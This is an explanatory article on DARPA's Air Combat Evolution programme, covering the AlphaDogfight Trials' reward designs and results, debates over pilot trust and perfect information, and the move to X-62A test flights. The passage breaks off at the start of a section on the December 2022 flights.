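# DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme and the fighter pilot as battle manager

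## What the programme set out to do

Air Combat Evolution (ACE) is a research programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays companies, universities and laboratories to develop military technology. ACE develops software that flies fighter aircraft in close combat, and studies whether pilots will trust the software enough to leave the flying to it. DARPA made the programme public on 8 May 2019. DARPA's *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019) gave two aims, to automate air-to-air combat and to free pilots "to concentrate on the larger air battle".

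Tim Grayson, who directed the Strategic Technology Office, the DARPA office that ran ACE, described the programme in DARPA (2020) as ultimately an effort to work out how to teach people to trust autonomy. Most public attention has gone to the automation, and Grayson acknowledged that much of the excitement came from the software's success in simulated fights.

### Why a rare kind of fight became the test

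A dogfight is air combat at close range, or "within visual range", in which each pilot manoeuvres to get behind the other and fire. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) traces the practice to the First World War and describes it as a three-dimensional geometry problem, limited by what aircraft and pilots can physically do. Pilots balance airspeed against altitude and try not to overshoot, because an attacker who flies past the target can then be attacked from behind. Combat beyond visual range, with radar and long-range missiles, first took place on a large scale in Vietnam and has gradually become the main kind of air combat as weapons and sensors have improved.

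DARPA's 2019 announcement said that dogfighting "should be rare in the future". DARPA nonetheless chose the dogfight because it is easy to score. It has a clear objective and a measurable outcome, and the physics of the aircraft limits what either side can do. This suits reinforcement learning, a method that trains software by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good outcomes. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) explains that fixed rules translate readily into a reward, and that a simulated dogfight runs much faster than a real one, so the software (the "agent") can fight many in quick succession.

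DARPA's other reason came from how air forces train pilots. New fighter pilots learn to dogfight as soon as they can take off, navigate and land, and DARPA called this stage a crucible for both performance and trust. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), co-written by Dan Javorsek, the Air Force officer who managed ACE, makes the same argument. Pilots have to master the basic manoeuvres before they go on to escort other aircraft or suppress air defences, and ACE would take software through the same stages. The paper adds that flight software now in service, such as autopilots and terrain avoidance, still follows fixed rules, and attributes this to a general lack of trust in systems that have learned their behaviour. The original call for proposals, which HigherGov's *Air Combat Evolution (ACE)* (2019) reproduces,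 treats the dogfight as a step between simple automation that operators already trust and the closer collaboration that mixed formations would need.

The comparison with pilot training assumes that success in dogfights indicates ability beyond dogfighting. A student who dogfights well shows the instructor judgement and composure that probably carry over to other missions, but an agent that wins dogfights may have learned only to win dogfights. The work DARPA wanted the pilot to take up instead also lacks most of the properties that make a dogfight a good test. There is no agreed score for choosing the right target, or for deciding that a fight is not worth having.

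### Mosaic warfare

DARPA wanted pilots to give their attention to a style of fighting it calls mosaic warfare. *Strategic Technology Office Outlines Vision for "Mosaic Warfare"* (2017) set out the reasoning. The United States had long relied on small numbers of superb but very expensive systems, such as stealth aircraft and advanced satellites. Comparable technology was now on sale around the world, while a new American system could take decades to develop and be obsolete on delivery. DARPA proposed combining many cheaper and simpler systems, crewed and uncrewed, in whatever arrangement the situation required. RAND (2021) called the concept radically different from how the US Department of Defense currently acquires, fields and employs its forces.

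In *DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare* (Magnuson, 2018), Tom Burns, a former director of the office, explains the name by comparing existing weapons to jigsaw pieces, each cut to fit one place in one picture, whereas a tile can go anywhere. Magnuson gives the example of four F-16s meeting four enemy fighters on roughly even terms. If the Air Force sends four inexpensive drones ahead of the F-16s, each with a different sensor or weapon, the enemy has twice as many aircraft to think about, and losing a drone costs the American side comparatively little.

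The American side has to manage this complexity too. Someone has to decide where each drone goes and what the rest should do when one is lost. Dan Patt, who coined the term with Burns, told Magnuson that it is "really hard" to keep so many pieces working towards one goal without perfect communications or a complete plan made in advance. In Magnuson's account, that work belongs to a commander, who picks and places aircraft as a football coach does players. ACE gave part of it to a pilot in the cockpit. A plausible reason, suggested by Patt's remark, is that a pilot near the fight may still be able to contact the drones when a distant headquarters cannot.

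A pilot in a dogfight has little attention to spare. He or she is pulling hard turns, straining to keep the opponent in sight and making a new decision every second or so. For the pilot to direct several other aircraft as well, something else has to do the manoeuvring. This is why an agent that can dogfight matters to mosaic warfare. It matters even if dogfights are rare, because a pilot who expects to have to take over at the first sign of trouble cannot give full attention to anything else.

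Pairing people with machines was already Pentagon policy. Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen* placed ACE within the Third Offset Strategy, which had guided American weapons development since November 2014. The strategy rested on the expectation that people working with machines would beat machines working alone. The article cited "freestyle" chess, in which players who could consult a computer had beaten both unaided humans and unaided computers. This is weak evidence for air combat, because a chess player has only one board to look at and can weigh the computer's suggestion before moving. Defense One acknowledged the difference in its closing line, which said that ACE would show how well such teams play "while being shot at".

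### Who decides what

*ACE*, DARPA's standing description of the programme, assigns the higher functions of air combat to the pilot and the lower ones to the software. The examples below apply that division to Magnuson's fight, with a pilot in one of the F-16s directing the drones.

| Function | An example of the decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement strategy | Fight now, or draw the enemy towards other forces | Pilot |
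| Selecting and prioritising targets | Deal first with the fighter that threatens a tanker | Pilot |
| Choice of weapon or effect | Fire a missile, or only jam the enemy's radar | Pilot |
| Engagement tactics | Turn with the opponent, or climb and come back down | Software |
| Aircraft manoeuvre | How hard to pull, how far to roll, how much throttle | Software |

The software flies both the uncrewed drones and the pilot's own aircraft. In DARPA's description, the pilot attends to the wider mission while "their aircraft and teamed unmanned systems" fight. The two kinds of flying place different demands on the pilot. A software mistake in the pilot's own jet may kill the pilot rather than just lose a drone, and the pilot has to keep working through turns that he or she did not choose and may not have seen coming.

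The line between the two sets of functions is also less firm than the table suggests. DARPA says the higher functions "may be performed by a human", which permits a human to do them but doesn't require it. In simulated fights in February 2021 the agents carried a gun and a missile, and Javorsek said in The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA’s Virtual Dogfights* that the fights allowed his team to assess how the agents handled restrictions meant to stop them hitting their own side. The software therefore made at least some of the judgements about when to shoot in those trials. ACE also included building software for battle management itself. According to Shephard Media's *DARPA selects Dynetics for ACE programme*, the engineering company Dynetics had a $2.6 million contract to develop an AI-driven system with which a single pilot could command large-scale air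 warfare. A pilot with such a system might spend much of the time approving its proposals rather than coming up with plans.

### The battle manager and the air battle manager

DARPA has used several names for the pilot in this new role. The 2019 announcement used "mission battle commanders", and the programme description uses "mission commander". In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), Javorsek called the pilot "a battle manager supervising multiple airborne platforms". "Battle manager" is the most descriptive name, though it could be confused with an existing career.

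The US Air Force already has air battle managers, officers who direct fighters and other aircraft by voice and data link from radar and communications consoles, on the ground or aboard large command aircraft. They do not fly the aircraft they work in, and they normally sit well back from the enemy. The human crews they direct can question an instruction or notice something the console does not show. ACE's battle manager would direct software from a fighter in or near the fight. Most air battle managers train specifically for that profession, whereas DARPA proposed to add the work to the duties of someone selected and trained to fly.

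The existing career in battle management shows that people can manage an air battle when it is their whole job and they have a crew around them, but it provides little evidence about whether one pilot could do so from a cockpit. The F-35 is probably a closer precedent. Defense One reported that military leaders already described its pilot as less a traditional pilot than a team captain, because the aircraft is easier to fly than older fighters and gathers so much data. However, the F-35 pilot still flies the aircraft in a close fight.

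### What trust means here

In research on automation, trust is a person's attitude that a system will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by being wrong. Trustworthiness is how well the system performs in the situation at hand. Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness. Over-trust tends to lead to misuse, where the person relies on the system in situations it handles badly. Under-trust leads to disuse, where the person turns down useful help.

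*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) describes a light two-seat aeroplane fitted with software that can fly it. A safety pilot on board monitors the aircraft and can disengage the software to take control. If such software landed well in calm air but badly in a gusty crosswind, a pilot who let it land in the crosswind would be over-trusting it, while one who switched it off in calm air would be under-trusting it and doing unnecessary work. A pilot with calibrated trust would leave it on in calm air and take over in the gusts, which requires knowing the software's limits and noticing when conditions exceed them.

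On this definition more trust is not always better, and DARPA did not make it entirely clear whether it wanted pilots to have more trust or better-calibrated trust. Its programme description promises methods to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict human trust". Calibration would increase the trust of a pilot who is too wary of good software, but reduce that of a pilot who is too impressed by a string of victories in simulation. SoarTech, the company that DARPA hired to work on trust, described the aim more carefully. Its system would estimate the pilot's trust from behaviour and physiological signals, compare the estimate with what the dogfighting software could do, and adjust the pilot's trust to match. Under a stricter rule that Javorsek gave in 2019, the fights would become harder and more realistic only after pilots were confident that the software could handle "bounded, transparent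 and predictable behaviors".

### Four technical areas, three phases

DARPA divided the work into four technical areas and, as it reported in DARPA (2020), had contractors for all of them by November 2020.

The individual and team tactics area was to produce the agents. Boeing, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems and physicsAI were each to extend one-against-one dogfights to two against two. SoarTech had the trust area, which covered both the measurement of trust and the displays and controls through which pilot and software would communicate. Dynetics and Lockheed Martin took on scaling, the attempt to carry performance and trust over from a single dogfight to battles among many aircraft of different types. They began by building a data set and a model from large exercises. For the full-size aircraft area, the flight-test company Calspan was to supply L-39 jet trainers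 that the software could fly with a human safety pilot on board. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a research centre in Maryland, says its job was to fit together the work of nine contractors.

The agents were to progress in three phases, from simulation to small uncrewed aircraft to full-size jets. Javorsek told The War Zone that the steps between phases mattered because earlier software had often proved brittle outside the simulator. Some of its solutions depended on quirks of the simulation that are absent in real flight. As of March 2021, the plan was to fly the small aircraft late that year and hold dogfights with the L-39 in late 2023 and 2024.

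The phases rank the tests by how real the flying is, not by how hard the pilot's new job is. DARPA planned to keep the battles among many aircraft as what its description called "operational-level simulated scenarios", informed by live data, which would lay the groundwork for live experiments later. Pilots would try the new displays in a real jet, and DARPA hoped for live dogfights between mixed teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. But even if everything had gone to schedule, ACE would have ended with software that had flown real fights and pilots who had managed large battles only in simulation.

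The main dates are these:

- **May to July 2019.** DARPA announces ACE and invites proposals.
- **August 2020.** An agent from Heron Systems beats an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator, at the end of a preliminary contest called the AlphaDogfight Trials.
- **February 2021.** At APL, pairs of simulated F-16s fight a single opponent in the first team contest of Phase 1.
- **February 2022.** DARPA's notice *Air Combat Evolution (ACE) Full-Scale Aircraft TA-4* (2022) confirms that Phase 1 is over and Phase 2 under way, and seeks bids for more work on full-size aircraft. Lockheed Martin later won a contract of $11.7 million for that work, as Defense Daily reported.
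- **February 2023.** DARPA (2023) reports that ACE's agents have flown a full-size jet. The aircraft is the X-62A, a modified F-16, and not the L-39 of the original plan.
- **April 2024.** DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) announces the first dogfight tests in the air between an F-16 under software control and one with a human pilot. AFCEA's *DARPA Partners With Cubic Defense in Air Combat Evolution Program* dates the flights to 2023.

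The four entries that report fights or flights all record something the software did, but DARPA's case for the programme rests on two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that software can fly the fight in a real aircraft against an opponent who is trying to win. The second is that a pilot relieved of flying can and will manage the battle. The pilot has to make good decisions for several aircraft while riding in one that turns hard under the software's control. Even a pilot who can do this may keep watching the dogfight instead.

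## Simulated dogfights: the AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials as a preliminary to ACE, to find out whether software could learn to dogfight at all and to attract companies that did not usually work for the Pentagon. The trials ran entirely in simulation from November 2019 to August 2020. DARPA chose eight teams: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. According to DARPA, the smallest entrant had four people. Heron, the eventual winner, had about 30.

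### The contest

APL built the simulator and ran the events. In the first two trials, in November 2019 and January 2020, the teams' agents fought opponents that APL had developed. DeMay and colleagues, who ran the contest at APL, describe opponents of increasing sophistication. The simplest, Zombie, flew straight and level like a cruise missile. Bud, a scripted opponent, recognised the state of the fight and picked a prepared response. The most advanced, AlphaMav0, had learned by fighting earlier copies of itself. The teams' agents first fought each other in May 2020, in an online scrimmage that DARPA added when the pandemic delayed the final.

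The agents improved quickly. They could barely fly at the first trial, according to Aviation Week's *AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*. By the second, Javorsek said, their flying looked to his pilots much like basic fighter manoeuvres, the standard turns and reversals that students learn.

*AI Claims "Flawless Victory" Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight* (Trevithick, 2020) reports that the teams flew simulated F-15s in the first trial and F-16s afterwards. The simulator used JSBSim, an open-source program that calculates how an aircraft responds to its controls. Researchers still use JSBSim to train dogfighting agents (Greco, 2026). Each agent had to operate the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle directly, up to 50 times per simulated second, whereas the software in many earlier studies chose from a set of ready-made manoeuvres.

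The gun was much less realistic than the aircraft. It had no trigger. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone extending from its nose. Pope and colleagues, who built Lockheed Martin's agent, give the cone's width as 2 degrees, while Heron's engineers spoke of 1 degree. The two agree if Heron measured from the centre line. Such a cone is about 105 feet across at its far end and only 17 feet across at 500 feet. Within it, the damage depended on the distance *d* in feet:

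damage per second = (3000 − *d*) / 2500

The damage rate was 1 at 500 feet, one half at 1,750 feet and zero at 3,000 feet, so an aircraft that kept its nose on the target did damage faster as it closed in. The simulated shots also took effect at once, whereas a pilot firing a real cannon has to aim ahead of a moving target because the shells take time to arrive.

A fight ended when one aircraft's health reached zero. An aircraft that sank below 1,000 feet, the "hard deck" that stood in for the ground, lost immediately. A fight still going after 300 seconds was a draw. Pope and colleagues do not list a collision as a possible ending.

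The simulator gave each agent its opponent's exact position, velocity, orientation and remaining health, with no sensor error. So an agent never had to search for the other aircraft or judge from its appearance which way it was about to turn.

### Lockheed Martin's agent

The simulator's own score counted only damage. An untrained agent would have learned little from this score, because it almost never points its nose within a degree of another aircraft and so would almost never receive a reward. DeMay and colleagues describe two remedies. "Reward shaping" gives the agent extra points for useful behaviour along the way, and "curriculum learning" starts it on easier versions of the task. They warn that shaping can encourage behaviour the designers did not intend.

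Lockheed Martin used both. Its agent, PHANG-MAN, had two layers. The lower layer held three "policies", neural networks that each turned the state of the fight into control movements. The Control Zone policy tried to get behind the opponent and stay where it could not be shaken off. The Aggressive Shooter and the Conservative Shooter tried to score hits from any direction. In the upper layer, another network, the policy selector, chose ten times a second which of the three would control the aircraft.

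What distinguished the three was mainly their rewards, which Lockheed's team wrote in terms of two angles. The track angle is the angle between the agent's nose and the opponent, and is zero when the agent points straight at it. The adverse angle measures how far the agent is from being directly behind the opponent. It is zero on the opponent's tail and 180 degrees in front of its nose. Dividing each by 180 gives *θ* and *φ*, which run from 0 to 1. The main reward for the Control Zone policy was:

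position reward = (*θ* − 2) · *S*(*φ*) − *θ* + 1

*S* rises smoothly from near 0, when the agent is well behind the opponent, to near 1, when it is well in front. With *S* at 0, the formula reduces to 1 − *θ*, so the agent earns a full point for pointing straight at the opponent from behind and nothing for pointing directly away. With *S* at 1, the reward is −1 whichever way the agent points. This policy therefore learned to treat a head-on pass as just as bad as having an enemy on its tail.

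The full set of terms was:

| Reward term | Behaviour it encouraged | Networks that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Get behind the opponent and point at it | Control Zone |
| Closing speed | Approach from behind, more gently as the gap shrinks | Control Zone |
| Minimum distance | Do not run up closer than about 800 feet from behind | Control Zone |
| Track angle | Point at the opponent from any direction | Both shooters, selector |
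| Own gun | Hold the opponent in the cone | All |
| Opponent's gun | Stay out of the opponent's cone | All |
| Altitude | Stay above about 1,300 feet, clear of the hard deck | All |

The two shooters differed in how distance affected their reward. The Aggressive Shooter received up to twice as much reward for a hit at about 1,000 feet as for one near the edge of the gun's range, and learned to take damaging shots that could leave it exposed. The Conservative Shooter received the same reward for a hit at any range, and learned to hold a scoring position even when the score was low.

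All four networks learned by a method called soft actor-critic. One part, the critic, estimates how much future reward an action will bring, and another, the actor, shifts towards the actions that the critic rates highly. The actor tries to maximise the expected total, over the whole fight, of

*r* + *α* · *H*

where *r* is the reward at each moment, *H* is the entropy of the policy and *α* sets how much entropy counts. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices over the available actions. Rewarding it keeps the agent trying alternatives, where it might otherwise settle on the first tactic that works.

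The team trained the lower policies first, for up to a month each. It then froze them and trained the selector for up to a week, so that the selector did not have to choose between policies that were still changing. The selector's reward was based mostly on hits given and received, which kept it close to the contest's scoring. The agent first trained against easy scripted opponents. Once it was winning more than half its fights, the team added harder opponents, including earlier versions of PHANG-MAN and imitations of rival teams' agents, and matched it most often with those it still struggled to beat.

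The version Lockheed entered won 191 of 300 test fights against three of the company's own agents, lost 57 and drew the rest. Many of these fights were close, and the team found that an agent could win on one type of graphics processor and lose the identical fight on another. The processors' outputs differed by about one part in a million, and the difference compounded over 50 control movements a second until the aircraft were in different places. The team fixed this by truncating the numbers to a few decimal places.

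### Heron's agent and the "4 billion"

Heron used a single learned policy, called Falco, for everything from moving the controls to choosing tactics. Brett Darcey, a vice president of the company, credited the win to this "end-to-end" approach when he spoke to Host for *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win*. He said rivals had relied on expert systems or hybrid hierarchies.

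Darcey described the training in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020). The reward was simple and depended mainly on the angle and distance to the target. Heron began with soft actor-critic, the method Lockheed used, but its agents stopped improving, so it switched to proximal policy optimisation in about February or March 2020. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* explains that this method limits how far any one update can change a policy, because a bad update can undo earlier learning.

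Falco trained against a league of 102 agents. Benjamin Bell, its lead developer, told Aviation Week that the agents differed in their rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft. An agent that fights only copies of itself may learn to beat just one style of flying, and Bell believed that the league's variety made Falco robust. Heron also rewarded smooth control. Falco moved its controls about ten times a second, while many competitors moved theirs 50 times. At that rate, Falco had to anticipate its own path about three seconds ahead to keep a target in the cone.

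The tactic that won the contest emerged from this league, without anyone at Heron programming it. According to Darcey, the agents became so good at conventional manoeuvring that they could no longer get behind one another, and their fights ended in draws. Some agents then learned to shoot head-on in the opening seconds, as the two aircraft flew at each other. These agents won more often, so Heron selected them.

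Accounts differ on how much practice Falco had. Aviation Week refers both to "at least 4 billion training examples" and to billions of dogfights, and DIGIT reported more than 4 billion simulations. Darcey told Overt Defense that the 4 billion were units of time, which he thought were a tenth of a second each. That makes 400 million seconds, or just under 13 years of flying. He also gave a conflicting total of 31 years. Even over 31 years, each unit would last only about a quarter of a second, far too short for a dogfight, so the 4 billion must be time steps. Thirteen years of flying would amount to at least 1.3 million dogfights if every one ran to the 300-second limit, and to several million if most ended sooner.

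### The final

The final took place on 18–20 August 2020. The eight agents fought APL's opponents on the first day and each other on the second, and the best four advanced to a knockout with 20 fights in each match. In the semi-finals, Lockheed beat PhysicsAI 13 kills to 2 and Heron beat Aurora 17 to 2. Heron then beat Lockheed 16 to 4. Across the event, Falco scored 213 kills against other agents and died 16 times, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*.

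Lockheed's PHANG-MAN lost to Falco despite scoring 7% more hits. It fired from further away, where each hit did less damage. Inside about 800 feet it tended to break off and position itself for the next pass, while Falco kept attacking. Pope and colleagues suspect this happened because they trained it with aircraft that had ten times their normal health. They had done so because fights otherwise ended almost as soon as the shooting began, which left little to learn from. An agent with that much health has time to wait for a better position. PHANG-MAN also had no information about its opponent's health, so it let damaged opponents go. When it survived the first exchange, it usually gained the advantage.

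Heron's win therefore does not show that its single policy is a better design than Lockheed's hierarchy. The 2024 survey recommended more use of hierarchical models. Timing also mattered. Darcey said that Heron had a large lead in April, when the final was originally due, but that its rivals then caught up, and he was unsure whether it would have won in June or July.

Falco's last opponent was an F-16 pilot whom DARPA identified only by his call sign, "Banger". He belonged to the District of Columbia Air National Guard and had recently graduated from the Air Force's course for F-16 weapons instructors, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reported. He had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. For the match he sat in a chair with replica controls and wore a virtual-reality headset. They fought five times from neutral starting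 positions, and Falco won all five without being hit. It hit Banger as the aircraft first passed each other, or soon after.

The rules barred the agents from learning during the event, but Banger could adapt. Before the last fight he said the standard methods were not working and he would try something else, according to The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020). He turned hard, changed the plane of his turns to spoil Falco's aim and took the fight lower. Going low was sensible because, Bell said, Heron's agents had flown into the hard deck in almost half of their defensive situations in earlier trials. Heron had since worked to eliminate this problem, and Falco stayed above the hard deck, got behind Banger and shot him down.

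DIGIT reported that Banger survived longer with each round. DeMay and colleagues are more cautious, and describe only the fifth fight as one in which he got through the opening passes. DARPA did not stage a sixth fight, so it is unclear whether Banger was beginning to find an answer to Falco or the fifth just went better than the others.

### How much five wins prove

Suppose that Falco had the same chance, *p*, of beating Banger in every fight, and that no fight affected the next. Its chance of winning *n* fights in a row would then be *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. The 95% lower confidence bound is the value of *p* at which such a run would happen only one time in twenty:

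lower bound = 0.05^(1/*n*)

For five wins out of five the bound is 0.549. The result therefore supports a true win rate above about 55%, and no more than that. Two evenly matched opponents would produce a 5–0 result for a given side once in 32 matches, so the score is fairly good evidence that Falco was the better of the two. It is poor evidence of how much better. The bound rises slowly as an unbroken run gets longer:

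| Successes in a row | Success rate supported (95% lower bound) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

The calculation also assumes that the fights were alike, but Banger changed his tactics as he went. It covers only one pilot in one simulator under one set of rules, and another pilot might have avoided the head-on pass from the start.

Pope and colleagues report that PHANG-MAN also beat a graduate of the weapons instructors' course 5–0, which adds a little evidence. Treating the two matches as a single run of ten would raise the bound to 74%, but that figure would combine two different agents, and if both faced the same pilot, it would tell us nothing about other pilots. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, Colin Price, who commanded a US Navy F/A-18 squadron, counted 15 valid gun shots by Falco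 and none by Banger. That suggests a wide margin, but the shots aren't 15 separate trials, because a pilot who has lost the advantage in a fight is likely to be hit again. Falco did less well against Lockheed's agent, which also had perfect information and no fear of a head-on pass, and which won four of their 20 fights.

### Perfect information

The most serious objection came from John Venable, a 25-year Air Force veteran who had flown F-16s. In *Are The Days Of Manned Fighters REALLY Numbered?*, Venable (2020) used fighter pilot John Boyd's well-known model of dogfighting, in which a pilot observes the opponent, orients the opponent's movement in relation to his or her own aircraft, decides what to do, and acts. Venable accepted that software could decide and act, but he considered observing and orienting the most important parts of the skill, and the simulator had done both for Falco.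 He argued that no fighter then in service could have supplied the same data. Even the F-35, whose cameras cover every direction, could not tell which way an opponent's nose was turning unless the opponent was in front of it, where the radar could track it.

He illustrated the point with a training flight over Korea in the early 1990s, when he flew alone against two other F-16s. A radio fault forced his opponents to coordinate on a frequency he could hear. Whenever one of them turned away to regain speed, he announced it, so Venable knew which aircraft he could ignore for the moment. With this information, Venable won all five fights, matching Falco's 5–0 score, although a single aircraft normally loses against two.

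Heron's Darcey agreed that the agent had a great advantage, and said the purpose had been to show that the technology deserved to be taken seriously. DeMay and colleagues likewise list perfect information among the contest's unrealistic features. APL had tried to make the contest fairer by designing Banger's display to match what the agent received. His headset showed the opponent's distance, relative height and closing speed, and a marker pointing to the other aircraft when it was out of view. But a pilot has to read and interpret the numbers during a hard turn, while the agent received every value directly, many times a second.

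The objection limits what the result shows about real aircraft, but the trials still showed that software can manoeuvre and aim extremely well when it is given the position of everything. They could not measure how much of that skill survives with poorer data. The head-on shot is probably the most vulnerable part, since it depends on keeping a very fast-closing target within a degree of the nose. Pope and colleagues listed imperfect and partial information as future work. Heron planned to move to small drones, but at first it meant to keep giving the agent its opponent's position. Live sensors came only with the later flights of full-size jets.

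Javorsek was concerned that Falco, too, might depend on quirks of its simulator. He told The Next Web that modelling and simulation is "doomed to succeed" and that he had noticed some peculiar behaviour in the fights.

### Forbidden shots and missing g-forces

American pilots in training may not fly within 500 feet of each other, or fire the gun at an opponent who is coming almost straight at them. Javorsek said that both aircraft routinely broke these rules. Falco sometimes passed within 100 feet of its opponents. The rules exist mainly to prevent collisions, but the Center for Public Integrity said that even in war, a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the wreckage.

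Banger thought the rules had put him at a disadvantage even though they did not apply in the simulator. Years of training had made him reluctant to point his aircraft at another one, and Falco exploited that reluctance. Price agreed that few pilots would attempt a head-on shot. The pilot has a target for about three seconds and has to track it, judge the shot and fire while avoiding a collision, whereas Price noted that Falco put no effort into self-preservation.

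One reply is that real combat has no such rules, and that an uncrewed aircraft can accept risks a pilot would not. Banger said that in a war he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take that shot. This is a good argument for drones, but it works less well when the software is flying the pilot's own jet. Darcey replied instead that when Lockheed's agent and Banger avoided the head-on pass, Falco could still get behind them by conventional manoeuvring. The fifth fight supports him, but it is the only clear example against a human.

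The lack of g-forces mostly favoured Banger. In the last fight both aircraft turned for a long time at 9 g, nine times the normal force of gravity. In a real jet, a pilot has to tense the legs and abdomen and control every breath to stay conscious at that level. Price had once held 9 g for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge, and went home afterwards to nap. Banger avoided this strain, but he also lost the physical sensations that help a pilot judge how an aircraft is flying. Price observed, however, that modern flight controls already provide less of that feel than older ones did. According to DIGIT, Falco had to stay within the g-forces a human could bear, so it did not win by turning harder than any pilot could.

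Price was nonetheless impressed. Besides its aim, he praised how well Falco managed its speed and height, which takes some of even a skilled pilot's concentration. He was confident that such software, given the data already available in his cockpit, could take a missile shot faster than he could, and he was ready to have it there as an aid. In Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation*, Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who commentated for DARPA, credited Falco with "superhuman aiming ability" but said the result held for a limited area and a specific scenario. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former Navy fighter pilot, was less surprised. She wrote on Twitter that humans had no chance because dogfighting is a matter of flying at the edge of what the aircraft can do for as long as possible. She said she would pay attention when software could reliably tell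 combatants from non-combatants.

### A contest without a battle manager

The AlphaDogfight Trials tested the agents' flying and did not put a pilot in the battle manager's role. The only human in the final was the opponent, who flew one aircraft against another and had no drones to direct or targets to choose between.

Falco could not have worked with a battle manager. Darcey told Overt Defense that the agent could not accept input from a human or anyone else. He also expected it to struggle beside a human wingman, because it would act as if the wingman would make the same head-on passes, and a human would not.

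The trials did not measure trust either. Javorsek's stated goal was to earn fighter pilots' respect, and he told Aviation Week that he would count it a success if even a couple of pilots came away thinking that Falco looked intelligent. Banger said that it would show a lack of integrity to claim that he did not trust the software's fine control and its ability to score kills. His testimony is valuable because he had just lost to the software five times, but he was judging its marksmanship as an opponent. Trusting it to fly his own aircraft while he attended to something else would expose him to a risk that he did not face in the simulator.

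Darcey thought a lot of work remained before people and such agents could fight on the same side. He pointed to professional players of *Dota 2*, a team video game, who said that playing alongside OpenAI's software had felt like solving a puzzle, because they had to keep working out what the software needed them to do.

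## Real dogfights: the X-62A flights of 2022 to 2026

The AlphaDogfight Trials could not show whether software that had learned to fight in a simulator would do as well in a real fighter. DARPA began testing this in December 2022 at Edwards Air Force Base in California, where ACE's agents took control of the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 owned by the US Air Force Test Pilot School. In September 2023 the agents flew it against a human-piloted F-16. The school has since used the aircraft to test agents that dodge simulated missiles and intercept other jets.

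### How software flies the aircraft

The X-62A first flew in 1992, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *X-62 Variable-Stability In-Flight Test Aircraft*, and has spent most of its career imitating other aircraft. When a student moves the stick, a computer makes the F-16 respond as another aircraft would. James Valpiani, the school's commandant, says in Prince's *The AI Test Force* that it can mimic anything from a C-17 transport to a Cessna. The computer was therefore already between the pilot and the control surfaces, and an upgrade completed in 2022 allowed an agent to send it commands.

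According to Aerospace Testing International, the upgrade combined three systems. Calspan supplied a new version of the simulation system that lets the jet imitate other aircraft. Lockheed Martin supplied the Model Following Algorithm, which makes the jet behave like a chosen aircraft, and the System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS), through which outside software sends commands.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of safety software on the X-62A. The software commands a load factor (how many g to pull) and a roll rate. SACS converts the load factor into a pitch rate, which is how fast the nose should move up or down, and lower layers of software work out how far to move the elevator, ailerons and rudder. If ACE's agents sent their commands the same way, which seems likely, they had an easier job than the AlphaDogfight agents, which moved the simulated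 control surfaces themselves. The jet's own software would keep it stable, so an agent's mistake would usually cause a bad turn rather than a loss of control.

The X-62A's safety system dates from the late 1990s, and the engineers who upgraded the aircraft left it unchanged. The Air Current reports that it monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental software, steadies the jet and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and a safety pilot for ACE, said the recovery can be disconcerting because for a moment things still seem to be getting worse. Gray called the agents "completely unproven robots", but he rated every flight as low risk, no more dangerous than ordinary flying in an F-16.

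The safety pilot can also switch the agent off at any time. Valpiani told Prince that these two protections let the school fly very immature software, which may perform poorly, without really endangering the crew. They also make the flights harder to interpret, because a safe flight shows that the aircraft and crew can contain an agent's errors but is weaker evidence of how many errors the agent makes.

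### What happened to the L-39s

DARPA originally planned to use L-39 jet trainers. In 2020 it gave Calspan a four-year, $14.1 million contract to convert up to four of them, as I-Connect007's *Calspan Awarded DARPA Air Combat Evolution Contract* (2020) reported. The aircraft were to fly from Niagara Falls, over Lake Ontario. Calspan says it instrumented and flew one L-39 to help develop dogfighting algorithms. DARPA then used the X-62A instead.

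DARPA also dropped the small uncrewed aircraft it had planned to use before full-size jets. Ryan Hefron, the Air Force officer who managed ACE after Javorsek, said in DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that using the X-62A let the programme skip them and saved a year or more. His explanation does not cover the L-39s, but once a real fighter could take commands from an agent, a converted trainer would have added little to the tests of the agents' flying.

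A small fleet of trainers might have added more to the study of pilots. It could have given more pilots time with an agent than a single, heavily booked test aircraft, and Calspan's contract covered the displays and controls pilots would use to work with the software, as well as the algorithms.

### December 2022: a real jet and simulated opponents

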